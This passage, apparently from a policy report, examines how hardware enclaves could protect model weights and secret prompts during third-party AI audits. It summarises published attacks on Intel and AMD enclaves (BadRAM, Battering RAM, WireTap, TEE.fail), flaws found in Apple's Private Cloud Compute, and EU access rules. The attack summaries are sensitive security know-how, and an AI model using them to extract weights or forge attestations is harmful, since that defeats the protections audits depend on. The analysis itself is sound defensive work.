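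- Refuse old firmware. AMD publishes the version numbers that an attestation report should show once a machine has the fix for Fabricked.
- Accept reports only from the processor that both sides inspected, and keep the key release service offline at other times. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest the second measure for particularly risky models. A thief with a stolen attestation key would then have little chance to use it.

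Only the second precaution protects against a dishonest host, but it makes the secrets' safety depend partly on the people watching, which enclaves were supposed to avoid. Still, a thief would have to defeat both the hardware and the supervision, which is considerably harder than defeating either alone.

Keeping the audit short gives an attacker less time to collect measurements. This helps against slow side channels, but less against fast attacks such as BREAKFAST, which needed at most 25 milliseconds.

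A fully patched server can still have flaws that nobody has published. In October 2025, a server with every available update was still vulnerable to Fabricked and BREAKFAST. AMD and the researchers knew this, but an auditor had no way to find out. New flaws keep appearing. AMD (2026) announced another group in February, found in its own audits and those of outside companies. One of them could let an attacker switch on a debugging interface in the chip.

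Past attacks on the machine are also a problem. If someone extracted a Milan chip's root seed last year, reinstalling clean firmware won't make the seed secret again. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* makes the same point about the irreplaceable keys that Intel burns into its chips during manufacturing. For a valuable model, it would be worth buying new processors and guarding them from delivery onwards.

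Manufacturers also decline to fix some leaks. Researchers showed that a hypervisor could spy on virtual machines through the features that allocate cache and memory bandwidth. AMD replied in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* that SEV-SNP doesn't promise to prevent such techniques. The audit team can guard against them by supervising the hypervisor, but shouldn't expect a patch.

Bugs in the enclave's own software are another weakness. The Record's *New SmashEx attack breaks Intel SGX enclaves* (2021) cites a study that found 35 vulnerabilities in eight toolkits for building enclave programs. The SmashEx attack could corrupt an enclave's data as well as leak it. An audit program with a flaw like this would still pass attestation.

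Supervising the host also doesn't protect against code that the two sides bring in. In the sandbox design described earlier, the auditor's secret scoring program runs on the same processor as the developer's serving code, so it might extract information about the model by timing cache accesses. Running the scoring program only after the model has finished, on a separate machine if possible, removes most of this risk. The ten-bit limit on the score also restricts how much information the program could pass on.

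## Who should host the hardware, given what physical access allows?

Supervision would matter much less if the host could not reach the secrets. Trask and colleagues claim that the host already could not reach them in the 2024 rehearsal, and that the enclave could therefore run on either side's own cloud or on a third party's.

Apart from the software flaws already described, the claim holds fairly well against a host that never touches the machine, but it fails against one that can open the server. Researchers have shown this with four attacks since late 2024, none of which needed more than about $1,000 of equipment.

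### Four attacks on the memory

An enclave's data leaves the processor encrypted and crosses the motherboard to separate memory modules. Someone who has opened the server can reach the modules and the connections to them.

BadRAM (2024), an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, made a memory module appear twice its real size, so that two addresses led to the same memory. SEV-SNP checks who may use each address, but a host could bypass the check by using the second one. SecurityWeek reports that the equipment cost less than $10 and that the researchers could alter encrypted data or restore old copies of it. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates the problem as medium severity. It says an attacker could use physical access, or deep administrator rights on a machine with a non-standard module. Newer firmware checks for duplicate addresses when the machine starts.

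The three attacks of 2025 used an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module. Battering RAM created duplicate addresses again, but only after the start-up check had passed. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, apparently a reply to Battering RAM, announces no fix, on the grounds that the published threat model excludes this kind of attack. WireTap recorded encrypted traffic on older Intel servers and recovered an SGX attestation key.

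Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, did the same on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Their set-up cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. On an Intel server that passed attestation as fully up to date, they needed only one signing operation to recover the key the processor uses to certify its attestation keys. They could then sign a valid SGX or TDX report for any software on any computer.

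Researchers took signing keys from a program inside a SEV-SNP virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. Hiding the ciphertext from the hypervisor doesn't help against someone who reads the memory traffic directly, and using code whose timing doesn't depend on the secret didn't help either.

| Attack | Target | Access needed | Equipment cost its authors give | What it gave the attacker | Maker's reply |
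|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | One-time access to a memory module | Under $10 | Power to alter or replay protected memory; forged attestation | Firmware check at start-up |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Interposer in the server | About $50 | SGX memory in plain text; forged SEV-SNP attestation | Outside the threat model; no fix |
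| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX on servers, with DDR4 memory | Interposer and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation key; forged SGX reports | Outside the threat model |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Interposer and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel certification key; forged SGX and TDX reports; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Outside the threat model; no fix |

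TEE.fail also undermined GPU attestation (The Hacker News, 2025). Chuang and colleagues paired a forged TDX report with a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer. This let them pass NVIDIA's attestation without breaking the GPU, even though their GPU workloads ran with no enclave protection. The software check that ties each GPU to the virtual machine wouldn't stop this, because a host that can forge the processor's report can falsely claim to be running that software.

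The host could extract the key a month before the audit, then remove the interposer and close the server, so inspectors who arrived on the day would find a normal machine. The host could then forge a report with that key, and both sides would release their own keys in response.

SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix TEE.fail. Neither company promised to stop such attacks, so their position is consistent. Chuang and colleagues attribute the problem to how people use the products. The makers design server enclaves for data centres where the operator guards the machines, but many customers choose enclaves so that they don't have to trust the operator. When one side hosts an audit, the other side relies on the enclave for the same reason. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) similarly concludes that customers of commercial services have to trust the cloud company to protect the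 hardware from physical attack.

### Why the encryption gives so much away

Server processors encrypt memory roughly like this:

C = E(K, address, data)

Here K is the key and C is the ciphertext. The formula includes nothing that changes with every write, so ciphertexts repeat, as in the side channels on AMD processors described earlier. It also has no version number, so if someone puts back an old C, the processor decrypts it as though it were current. Encryption that can detect this has a property called freshness.

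TEE.fail and WireTap relied on repeated ciphertexts, which can be enough to work out the key during a signing operation. According to the personal blog Unmitigated Risk, an attack called HyperTheft (2024) used them to extract a model's weights. BadRAM and Battering RAM also relied on the lack of a freshness check, which lets a host swap in old memory contents.

Intel's older SGX for PCs added a counter that changed with every write:

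C = E(K, address, counter, data)

The ciphertext then differs each time, even for identical data. But a terabyte of memory has about 15.6 billion blocks of 64 bytes, and their counters don't fit on the processor. They have to be stored in ordinary memory, where an attacker could roll them back. Further counters therefore protect them, in a tree whose top stays on the processor. If each counter in the tree covers eight below it, 512 megabytes of memory needs eight levels and a terabyte needs twelve. In the worst case, the processor has to check every level each time it reads memory.

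Intel faced a similar choice. Chuang and colleagues write that moving to simpler encryption let SGX protect one terabyte of memory, up from 512 megabytes. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, adds that Intel dropped the older design partly because it performed poorly. Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the encryption in existing processors, and Sakurai concludes that waiting for a hardware fix isn't realistic for now.

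Memory inside the processor's package would be much harder to reach, but it limits how much memory a machine can have. The H100's main memory is already inside its package, so the CPU beside it is the easier target.

### Four possible hosts

Since enclaves can't stop a determined host, the two sides have to consider what each possible host would gain from cheating.

The developer is the easiest host because the weights don't have to move. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes evaluations in which the model stays with the developer, who can't see which tests the inspector runs. It estimates that such a system is one to four years away, and warns that new chips may be needed because nobody knows how well current ones resist attack. The TEE.fail attack has since made that warning more serious. A developer that hosts the machine could read the prompts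 and sign any score it liked, and it has a clear motive to do both. Google was both developer and host in the 2026 pilot.

A regulator that hosts the hardware has little reason to falsify a result it will rely on itself, although it might if it wanted to keep a foreign model out of its market. The developer has to trust the regulator's staff with its weights. It also has to trust the regulator's ability to keep out foreign intelligence services, for which a room holding several companies' best models would be an excellent target.

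**A commercial cloud company** could host the hardware, and it would risk its business if it stole from customers. An interposer attack like TEE.fail requires both physical access and control of the operating system. In a large company, different people may well have the access and the control, in which case one dishonest employee couldn't carry out the attack alone. But an uninvolved company is hard to find, because the largest cloud companies also develop models or have invested in firms that do.

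**A jointly run neutral facility.** *TRUCE* (2024), a paper on keeping benchmarks private, compares two ways for an independent body to run a test. In one, both sides trust the body to keep the model private and the benchmark uncontaminated. In the other, the body runs an enclave, and both sides encrypt their files so that only the enclave can open them. Because the enclave is vulnerable to physical attacks, the second option requires much of the same trust in the body, unless the facility's staff can't get to the machine by themselves.

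| Host | Who could extract the weights | Who could read the prompts or forge a result | Who can halt the audit | Which state can seize the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nobody new; the developer already has them | The developer | The developer | The one where the developer keeps the machine, usually its home state |
| Regulator | The regulator's staff, or intruders in its building | The regulator's staff, or the same intruders | The regulator | The regulator's own |
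| Commercial cloud | Cloud staff with physical access | The same staff; also the developer, if it owns the cloud | The cloud company, or whoever rents the machine | The one where the data centre stands; the company's home state may also compel it |
| Neutral facility | Staff from both sides acting together, or a very capable intruder | The same | Either side, if both must agree to keep running | The one that hosts the facility |

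In every row, the developer can also stop the audit before it starts by withholding its key.

If police seized the machine, they would probably recover only the encrypted copy of the weights, because cutting the power destroys the memory keys. It would be more effective for a state to order the host to tamper with the machine in secret and wait for the developer to release its key. The legal powers of the host's country therefore matter as much as the host's own intentions, so a developer could trust a cloud company completely and still refuse to use its data centre in a particular country.

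*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, the ICML 2026 paper with the three-part design for examining a model's internals, describes three deployment topologies, or ways of setting up the hardware, which distribute trust differently. It offers three instead of settling on one to persuade as many developers as possible to take part. That seems sensible, because a developer that would never send its weights to a regulator might accept a machine in a cloud it already uses. The paper also calls for a pilot facility with a limited scope. Its claim that the confidential computing hardware is ready for production is harder to accept when the host has a motive to cheat.

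### Why developers want the weights to stay put

McCann-Sayles and Verma say that developers refuse deeper access mainly because it risks leaking weights or architecture, and that even the size of the weights can be sensitive. A host can see that size without attacking anything, because an encrypted file is about as large as the original. A developer could hide it by padding the one-terabyte file to, say, two terabytes.

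The most detailed list of the risks is in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, which held workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies in late 2025. It sorts the risks into seven categories, three of which apply directly to an outside host: theft of the model, stolen login credentials, and access that continues after the evaluation should have ended. Google supported the project. TheFRAMEWORK's scope excludes access by government regulators, so it offers little guidance on regulators as hosts, the option some developers may fear most.

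In 2024, RAND published a scale for how well an organisation protects its weights. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker the organisation could probably stop.

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state agencies and similar groups.
- SL5: top-priority operations by the most capable states.

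A developer that has paid for SL4 security at its own site gains little from it if a copy of the weights sits in a regulator's SL2 server room. The enclave adds some protection, but the equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs less than a good laptop. The hardware alone can't be counted on to stop even a fairly modest attacker who gets inside the building and has time to work. An audit site's security level therefore depends mostly on its guards, staff and network.

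The scale measures how well a host protects weights from thieves, including its own dishonest employees, but not whether the host itself would take them. A national intelligence agency might reach SL5, but a foreign developer would still be very unwilling to send it a model.

The risk also depends on how long a copy of the weights stays at the host's site. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer, and a 10% chance at the regulator's weaker site. Keeping a copy at the weaker site for two weeks adds a risk of about 10% × 2/52, or 0.4%, compared with 10% every year if the copy stays there permanently. The two-week risk could be higher, because a thief who knows the audit dates can prepare, but a short stay is still much safer than permanent storage.

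Commercial pressure may weaken developers' resistance to hosting their weights elsewhere. Pogorelec reports that customers increasingly ask AI companies to run valuable models on infrastructure the customers control, including clouds confined to one country. A developer that agrees to this for a bank will find it harder to tell a regulator that its weights can never leave its own infrastructure.

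### Sharing custody of the machine

An audit site doesn't have to be neutral if neither side can reach the machine alone. The two sides could put the server in a locked cage that opens only with a key from each of them, and each could post a guard. The auditor's guard would protect the prompts from the developer, and the developer's guard would protect the weights from the auditor, so neither side would have to trust the other's good intentions.

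The cage could stand in a data centre that already holds the weights, either the developer's own or a cloud it already uses, so the weights wouldn't go anywhere new. The developer could still cut the power, but it couldn't fit an interposer without the auditor noticing. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, outlines a system that also keeps confidential data inside a monitored facility, even in encrypted form, and can be added to existing AI hardware. Its author presents it as a conceptual design that others should try to break before anyone tests it in a lab.

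For a valuable model, joint custody would run roughly as follows.

1. The two sides buy new processors, motherboards and memory through a supplier that neither controls.
2. Both inspect the parts, assemble the server together and install the agreed firmware.
3. They reset any keys on the processor that someone might have copied earlier. Sakurai mentions a factory reset for Intel's SGX that can do this.
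4. They record the processor's identity, seal the server's case, and lock the cage.
5. Guards from both sides stay until the audit is over, with cameras on the cage.
6. The guards switch the server off, check the seals, and open the case together to look for anything added.

Seals and cameras work well against the interposer attacks because those need extra hardware in the server. They work less well against BadRAM, where the altered module can look normal, so the firmware check at start-up also matters. They don't protect against tampering that happened before the seals went on.

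Random selection helps with that earlier tampering. Suppose the two sides buy ten sets of parts, draw one for the audit, and take apart four of the other nine. If a supplier tampers with one set, there is a 10% chance that the audit will use it. If the supplier tampers with two, the chance that the audit uses one and the inspectors miss the other is 2/10 × 5/9, or about 11%. With three, it falls to about 8%. The supplier's chance of success never exceeds about 11%, provided that the inspectors can recognise a tampered part. The GPUs need their own checks, since buying spare sets of eight would cost far more.

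Posting one guard from each side around the clock for two weeks takes 84 eight-hour shifts, which cost little compared with the value of a frontier model. Keeping the guards attentive is harder. After nine nights of watching the machine, a guard may not look closely at a technician who comes to replace a fan. The two sides should agree beforehand that nobody opens the case during the audit, and that any repair means starting the audit again.

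Joint custody also doesn't address some threats. A powerful state might bribe or coerce guards on both sides, or order the site's owner to let its agents in. And if the chip maker has built a weakness into every processor, comparing ten of them won't reveal it, because all ten will be identical. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, regards the difficulty of auditing hardware as the biggest problem with enclaves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that manufacturers could build tamper-evident and tamper-proof measures into AI chips. These could replace some of the guards' work, but both sides would have to trust the manufacturer to get them right.

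Neither pilot tested any of this. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan that would come closer to doing so. The company wants to equip two servers, each with eight H100s, to check where computing takes place, what it is for, and which model is loaded. Independent attackers would then try to defeat the checks and publish their results. A list of what they broke would help someone choosing an audit site more than another successful demonstration would.

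### Proving where a machine is

Guarding a machine doesn't stop someone with a stolen attestation key from impersonating it from elsewhere. Several schemes try to prevent this by having someone vouch for who has a particular processor.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor is among the simplest schemes. Every processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the chip maker's certificate. The organisation that manages the machine signs a certificate containing that identifier. A verifier checks the attestation as usual, then checks that the two identifiers match. In Sakurai's tests on rented Intel machines, this added about 5 milliseconds. If the organisation discovers a problem, it can revoke its certificate without waiting for the chip maker. Sakurai works for Acompany, a Japanese company with a confidential computing laboratory, and the comparison in the table below relies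 on his account of the rival schemes.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud company | SEV-SNP only; meant for cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a separate security chip | The security chip may have flaws of its own; its signed statements take 300 to 550 milliseconds |
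| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations, by majority vote | Costly checks, including visits to the machine |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages machines | Relies on that organisation's physical security |

None of these schemes protects against the organisation that holds the machine. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own servers and leaves the organisation to secure those servers. If Google vouched for a server in its data centre, it would only confirm to the evaluators that the server was Google's, which would not be new information. The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closest to an independent check because its members can inspect a machine themselves, but an inspection can't show that nobody opened the case afterwards.

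The certificates also don't strictly show location. They identify who was responsible for a processor when the organisation issued the certificate. If someone carries the server out of the building, the certificate remains valid until the organisation notices and revokes it. The same is true if someone copied the key before the organisation bought the processor, unless the organisation reset the key on arrival.

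The two sides of a single audit don't need any of these schemes, because they can reject any processor except the one they inspected. Chuang and colleagues describe this as a stricter alternative to checking the location. The certificates are more useful when there are too many machines to inspect individually, such as when a developer serves the public from thousands of enclaves and wants to link them to an audit.

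## What does Apple's Private Cloud Compute show?

Apple already runs a large fleet of attested servers for the public. Private Cloud Compute (PCC), announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for the models on iPhones, iPads and Macs. Apple designed it so that nobody except the user, not even Apple's staff, can read those requests.

Many everyday requests go to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and found that proofreading and rewriting run on the device, while summarising an email or a note uses PCC. Users can't restrict the system to local models.

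The enclaves described so far take up only part of a machine, but in Apple's original design the whole PCC server, which Apple calls a node, is sealed, so there is no separate host software to keep out. The server runs a cut-down version of the iPhone's operating system on Apple's own chip.

### Five requirements

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements and the mechanisms meant to satisfy them.

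| Requirement | What it means | Main mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses a request only to answer it, and keeps nothing afterwards | The software deletes the data after replying; the disk's encryption key changes at every restart, so leftovers become unreadable |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, not promises | The server runs only code that Apple has signed; load balancers and other supporting systems never hold the keys to a request |
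| No privileged runtime access | Apple's engineers have no special way in, even during an outage | No remote shell, debugger or general-purpose log; only measurements specified in advance can leave |
| Non-targetability | Nobody can go after one person's data without attacking the whole system | Requests carry no identity, and each is encrypted for only a few servers |
| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can inspect the software and confirm that the real servers run it | A public log and published software images; devices reject servers running anything else |

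Non-targetability is the most unusual of the five. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early assessment by a security company, says nobody had applied the idea to machine learning before. Unlike Intel and AMD, Apple assumes that an attacker might break into a server and read what it is processing, and tries to limit what they gain.

If an attacker controls 10 of 10,000 servers and each device encrypts its request for five servers chosen at random, the chance that at least one of the five is compromised is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The attacker would collect a small random sample of requests but could not choose whose. To read a particular politician's requests reliably, the attacker would have to compromise many of the servers, which Apple would be more likely to notice.

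### The path of one request

Apple's description and Dittmar and colleagues' analysis together give the following sequence.

1. The device shows Apple's identity service that it may use PCC and receives a long-lived token. It exchanges this for a batch of one-time tokens. Apple signs both kinds blind, meaning that it can't see what it is signing and so can't later match a token to a user.
2. When the user asks for a summary, a load balancer offers the device a few servers that are likely to be free. The load balancer doesn't know who is asking, so it can't steer a chosen person towards a compromised machine.
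3. The device checks each server's certificate and attestation, and looks for the server's measurements in the public log.
4. It encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can open it, and attaches a one-time token.
5. A relay run by another company forwards the request. The relay sees the device's internet address but can't read the request. Apple's side can process the request but doesn't see the address.
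6. A gateway checks the one-time token. A server then decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The relay hides the user only as long as its operator and Apple don't share what they know. Step 6 also depends on the software, because no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete data it has decrypted.

### What outsiders can inspect

Apple publishes the software image of every production release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a relevant software update comes out first. It has also released the source code of some security-critical parts under a limited-use licence. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, these include the code that builds and checks attestations, and the filter that limits which log entries may leave a server.

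The virtual research environment lets anyone with a suitable Mac run a slightly modified version of the server software in a virtual machine. Researchers can check the log's consistency, start a published release, change it, and send requests to demonstration models. Apple also pays for reports of flaws. In 2024 it offered up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs the attacker's code with arbitrary permissions, $250,000 for remotely accessing a user's request data, and $100,000 for running code that attestation doesn't cover.

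None of this would help much if someone had altered the hardware. Apple therefore photographs each server's components at high resolution during manufacturing, then seals the case and arms a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check the server again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. The server receives the certificate that devices look for only after these checks.

The accounting firm EY (2026) examined this process for the year to April 2026 and judged Apple's controls effective. Each server has to pass five checks before it gets a certificate, and several people have to agree as part of the process. But Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC run some of the buildings that house PCC servers. Apple relies on those companies for physical security there, and EY did not examine them. Apple commissions these reports and updates them every quarter, and it states that they give no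 assurance about its AI services.

EY also states that only Apple's management, members of Apple's security research device programme, and Apple's business customers may rely on its findings, so a regulator would need a report addressed to it.

### What researchers have found

The most serious published flaw was in the program that sets up a server when it starts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that this program unpacked some archives without checking where the files inside would end up. An attacker who could supply the server's configuration could therefore write files with full administrator rights. Drinor, the researcher who found the flaw, used it to redirect the server's operating data to a machine he controlled.

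Apple describes the flaw more mildly in MITRE's public record, *CVE-2026-20685*, stating that an attacker in a privileged network position "may be able to leak sensitive information". The record also lists the release that fixed the flaw. Apple paid a bounty of $150,000, its 2024 maximum for attacks that steal request data from such a position.

Drinor found the flaw through the virtual research environment. The published source code also contained an empty function where a check on the software bundles should have been. This is good evidence that opening a system to inspection works, but it also shows that a server can run exactly the software Apple published and still be insecure.

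Dittmar and colleagues found several weaknesses in the tokens. The researchers could use a "one-time" token between two and five times. Servers accepted a one-time token and a long-lived token from different devices, although Apple's documentation said they checked that the two were linked. The servers also skipped the signature check on the long-lived token, even though the published source code includes it. A value stored with each one-time token could also reveal which requests came from the same device, but only to the server that processed them.

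None of these weaknesses let the researchers read anyone's requests. The missing signature check still matters for an audit, because an auditor relying on the source code would have been wrong about what the servers did. Outsiders can't rebuild PCC's software from source to check that the two match, and the published files lack the function names that make machine code easier to follow. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

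A more basic objection is that approved software might itself misuse the data. Husain and Nguyen (2026) raise this objection in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* about Apple Reference Image, a feature Apple introduced in September 2026 for proving that a photograph is genuine. The phone sends the raw photograph to PCC, which must decrypt it to produce the finished picture.

They built a small simulation with two photo-processing programs. Both programs were in the simulated log, both passed attestation, and both returned identical files for 27 test photographs. But one of them also kept a gradient computed from the photograph. For a simple layer that computes y = Wx + b from an input x, the gradients are:

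∂L/∂W = δxᵀ and ∂L/∂b = δ

Here L is the model's error, and δ measures how the error changes with y. Dividing any row of the first gradient by the matching number in the second gives x, the original image, as long as that number isn't zero. The stored gradient was effectively a scaled copy of the picture. It took up about 48 kilobytes, the size of a 64 × 64 colour image at four bytes per colour value.

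Husain and Nguyen ran their simulation without Apple's servers, approved both programs themselves, and don't claim that Apple trains on these photographs. Apple would have to publish such a program, and someone might spot the extra code, though perhaps not for 90 days. Still, serving code could keep an auditor's prompts in the same way, and comparing scores would not reveal it. The audit enclave protects the prompts by giving the stored copy no way out before the machine shuts down.

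### Gemini models and Google's servers

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the company's next models would draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini, and that the most demanding requests would run on Google Cloud. The Google Cloud servers use NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust.

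The five requirements stayed the same, but users now depend on more companies to meet them. Husain and Nguyen point out that each company brings its own firmware, attestation system and supply chain. Google also has physical control of the machines, so the attacks that involve opening a server and recording its memory traffic become relevant.

Apple added several protections for running Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud machines. It treats the firmware and the host's operating system as part of the trusted computing base, under the same rules on publication and access, rather than relying on the confidential virtual machine alone. A separate confidential virtual machine, which takes no outside input, holds the attested keys. An append-only ledger lists every Google Cloud machine in the fleet. For any component that could leak user data, attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust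 from independent vendors.

The two roots should help against a stolen attestation key. Someone who extracted Intel's key with the TEE.fail method could forge the Intel part of the evidence, but would still lack the other vendor's signature. How much this helps against Google depends on which vendors Apple chose for each component, and the announcement doesn't name them. If they were Intel and Google, a dishonest Google could in principle extract Intel's key from its own server and sign the Google part itself. NVIDIA's signature, or an inspection by Apple, would make that harder.

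Apple said that during a summer preview, the Google servers would move "gradually" towards the full set of protections. It also promised an updated security guide and, through its bounty programme, access to live servers in a research mode. By early October, Apple had published nothing further about PCC itself on its security research blog, so it is unclear whether every protection was in place when the preview ended.

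This version resembles an enclave audit more closely than the original does. Apple has to protect secrets on a machine Google owns, and Google has its own interests in AI. Apple therefore added a hardware inventory and a second vendor's signature, which suggests that it didn't consider ordinary confidential computing sufficient.

### WhatsApp and Google's own service

Meta built a similar system, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp such as summaries of unread messages. It uses AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, and a relay and anonymous credentials hide who sent each request. An outside company keeps the log of approved software, whereas Apple keeps its own.

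Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's Private Processing before launch and found serious gaps in the attestation. The enclave read some settings after the measurement, so a malicious insider could have used them to load unapproved code. The measurement also left out the tables describing the virtual machine's hardware, the same gap that exposed other SEV-SNP systems. Someone with a leaked enclave key could also have reused an old attestation report. Meta fixed these problems, but an audit team building its first enclave might make the same mistakes.

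Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models for phone features on Google's own AI chips. The security consultancy NCC Group found that timing differences in the relay might reveal a user's identity under some conditions, which Google considered a low risk. It also found three problems in the attestation code that could allow service disruption or attacks on the protocol. Overall, NCC Group judged that Google had limited the exposure of user data well, except if Google as an organisation decided to expose it. An auditor testing a Google model on that system would need protection from such a decision by Google.

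### What an audit could borrow

Apple's transparency log is useful because a user's device won't send a request to a server whose software isn't listed, so the user doesn't have to read the log. An audit's key release service could likewise refuse to release keys to unlisted software. The deadline for publishing the software would have to be much shorter than Apple's 90 days, because a two-week audit would be over long before then. Both sides should have the complete program before they release any keys.

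An audit team could also copy the research environment by publishing the audit program with a small public model and mock prompts, then paying people to find ways to extract the model or the prompts. Drinor's discovery suggests that this would find flaws that the two sides' own reviewers missed. The rewards would have to be generous, because a frontier model can be worth far more to a thief than Apple's largest bounty.

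Non-targetability could also help by hiding the auditor. If a developer served the public through a system like PCC, an auditor could send its 1,000 prompts as an ordinary user, and the developer could neither read them nor tell which requests were part of a test. The developer therefore couldn't route the auditor to a safer model. The audit would be limited to black-box access, but it would cover the same service the public uses.

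Dittmar and colleagues did something close to this. Apple offers no public interface for arbitrary questions, so they modified their own Macs to send standard benchmark questions to PCC. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test mentioned earlier, the model scored below Apple's published result when they used the prompting method Apple had described in 2024. They think differences in set-up explain much of the gap. The model's replies showed no sign that it remembered earlier requests, which fits Apple's claim of stateless computation but can't prove it.

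Apple's limits on heavy use hindered the researchers. One long-lived token allowed about 1,000 requests a day, but as few as 400 consecutive requests in a day could trigger a block lasting one to two months. The researchers worked around the limits by collecting tokens from several devices. A formal audit would need a larger allowance, issued in a way that didn't identify the auditor.

Spreading requests across many servers does not protect the weights, however. A compromised PCC server exposes only a small share of users' requests, but every server that runs a model needs that model's weights. A thief can attack whichever server is easiest, so the developer's weights are safer on one well-guarded machine than on many.

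### Why the trust arrangement doesn't fit

Apple designed the chip in the original PCC, wrote the software, certifies the servers, supplies the attestation, and runs the service, partly in its own buildings. Trail of Bits concluded in 2024 that the attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the keys behind it. This may be acceptable to someone who already trusts Apple with everything on their phone. An auditor can't accept the same arrangement from a developer, because the audit exists to check claims that the developer has an interest in making.

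PCC also protects only one kind of secret, users' data, which it hides from the operator. The model belongs to the operator or its partners and stays on servers running the operator's software. No outsider brings in code that might copy the weights, so Apple never had to deal with two parties who each want to hide their programs from the other.

Some of the features that protect PCC's users would hinder an auditor. Its servers have no debugging tools, which rules out most ways of examining a model's internals. They erase everything after each request, including any transcript that an audit might need in a dispute. They also run only code that Apple has signed, so an auditor would need Apple's approval to run a scoring program there.

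## When would a regulator use an enclave instead of other access?

A regulator can seek access beyond the system a developer has already built. It may have a legal right to the weights, or an agreement that lets its staff test a model before release. Whether it should use an enclave depends on what it can already demand and which secrets other kinds of access would expose.

### What the European Commission can demand

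The EU's AI Act gives its regulator unusually broad powers. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models) may evaluate a model to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the information it has already requested isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU. The Commission may request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can fine a developer that doesn't provide it. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

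Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, set a minimum speed for the system, and require the developer to switch off logging that would record the Commission's use of the model.

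A regulator with these powers doesn't need an enclave to overcome a developer's reluctance, but it still has to keep its own secrets from the developer. It can order the developer to stop logging, but can't easily tell whether the developer has obeyed. An attested program that both sides have read would give the regulator some evidence.

The regulation doesn't mention enclaves. A developer could suggest one during the "structured dialogue" that the AI Office may hold before it requests access. The Commission could still refuse, because developers must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. A sealed program that returns one number would probably be acceptable for a fixed test of dangerous knowledge, but not for an open-ended study of the model's internals.

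### Would an attested result count as evidence?

Neither Article 92 nor the regulation contains a rule on attested results, so the Commission would presumably weigh them like any other technical evidence. Documents sent to the Commission digitally must carry a qualified electronic signature, as defined in EU law. A signature from a chip's attestation key is unlikely to meet that definition, so a person would have to sign the document that contains the attestation.

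Keeping the prompts secret could be harder during a legal dispute than during the test. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond. The developer can see the documents behind the findings with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full versions under a confidentiality agreement. If the findings depend on a score from 1,000 secret prompts, those experts will want to read the prompts to challenge the grading.

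The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases, when disclosure would harm the document's supplier more than it would help the defence. The right of access also excludes the Commission's own confidential information, although the Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. An auditor that supplies its own prompts should ask beforehand how the Commission would treat them.

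Evidence also has to last, because the Commission has five years to fine a developer for a breach, and steps in its investigation can extend this to ten. By then, the enclave will have wiped its memory, and researchers may have found a way to forge reports from that type of chip. The auditor should therefore keep the raw attestation report, the certificates, the chip maker's revocation list from the day of the audit, and the encrypted transcript.

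### The code of practice

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to use qualified outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already accepted as safe or they can't find an evaluator after a proper search.

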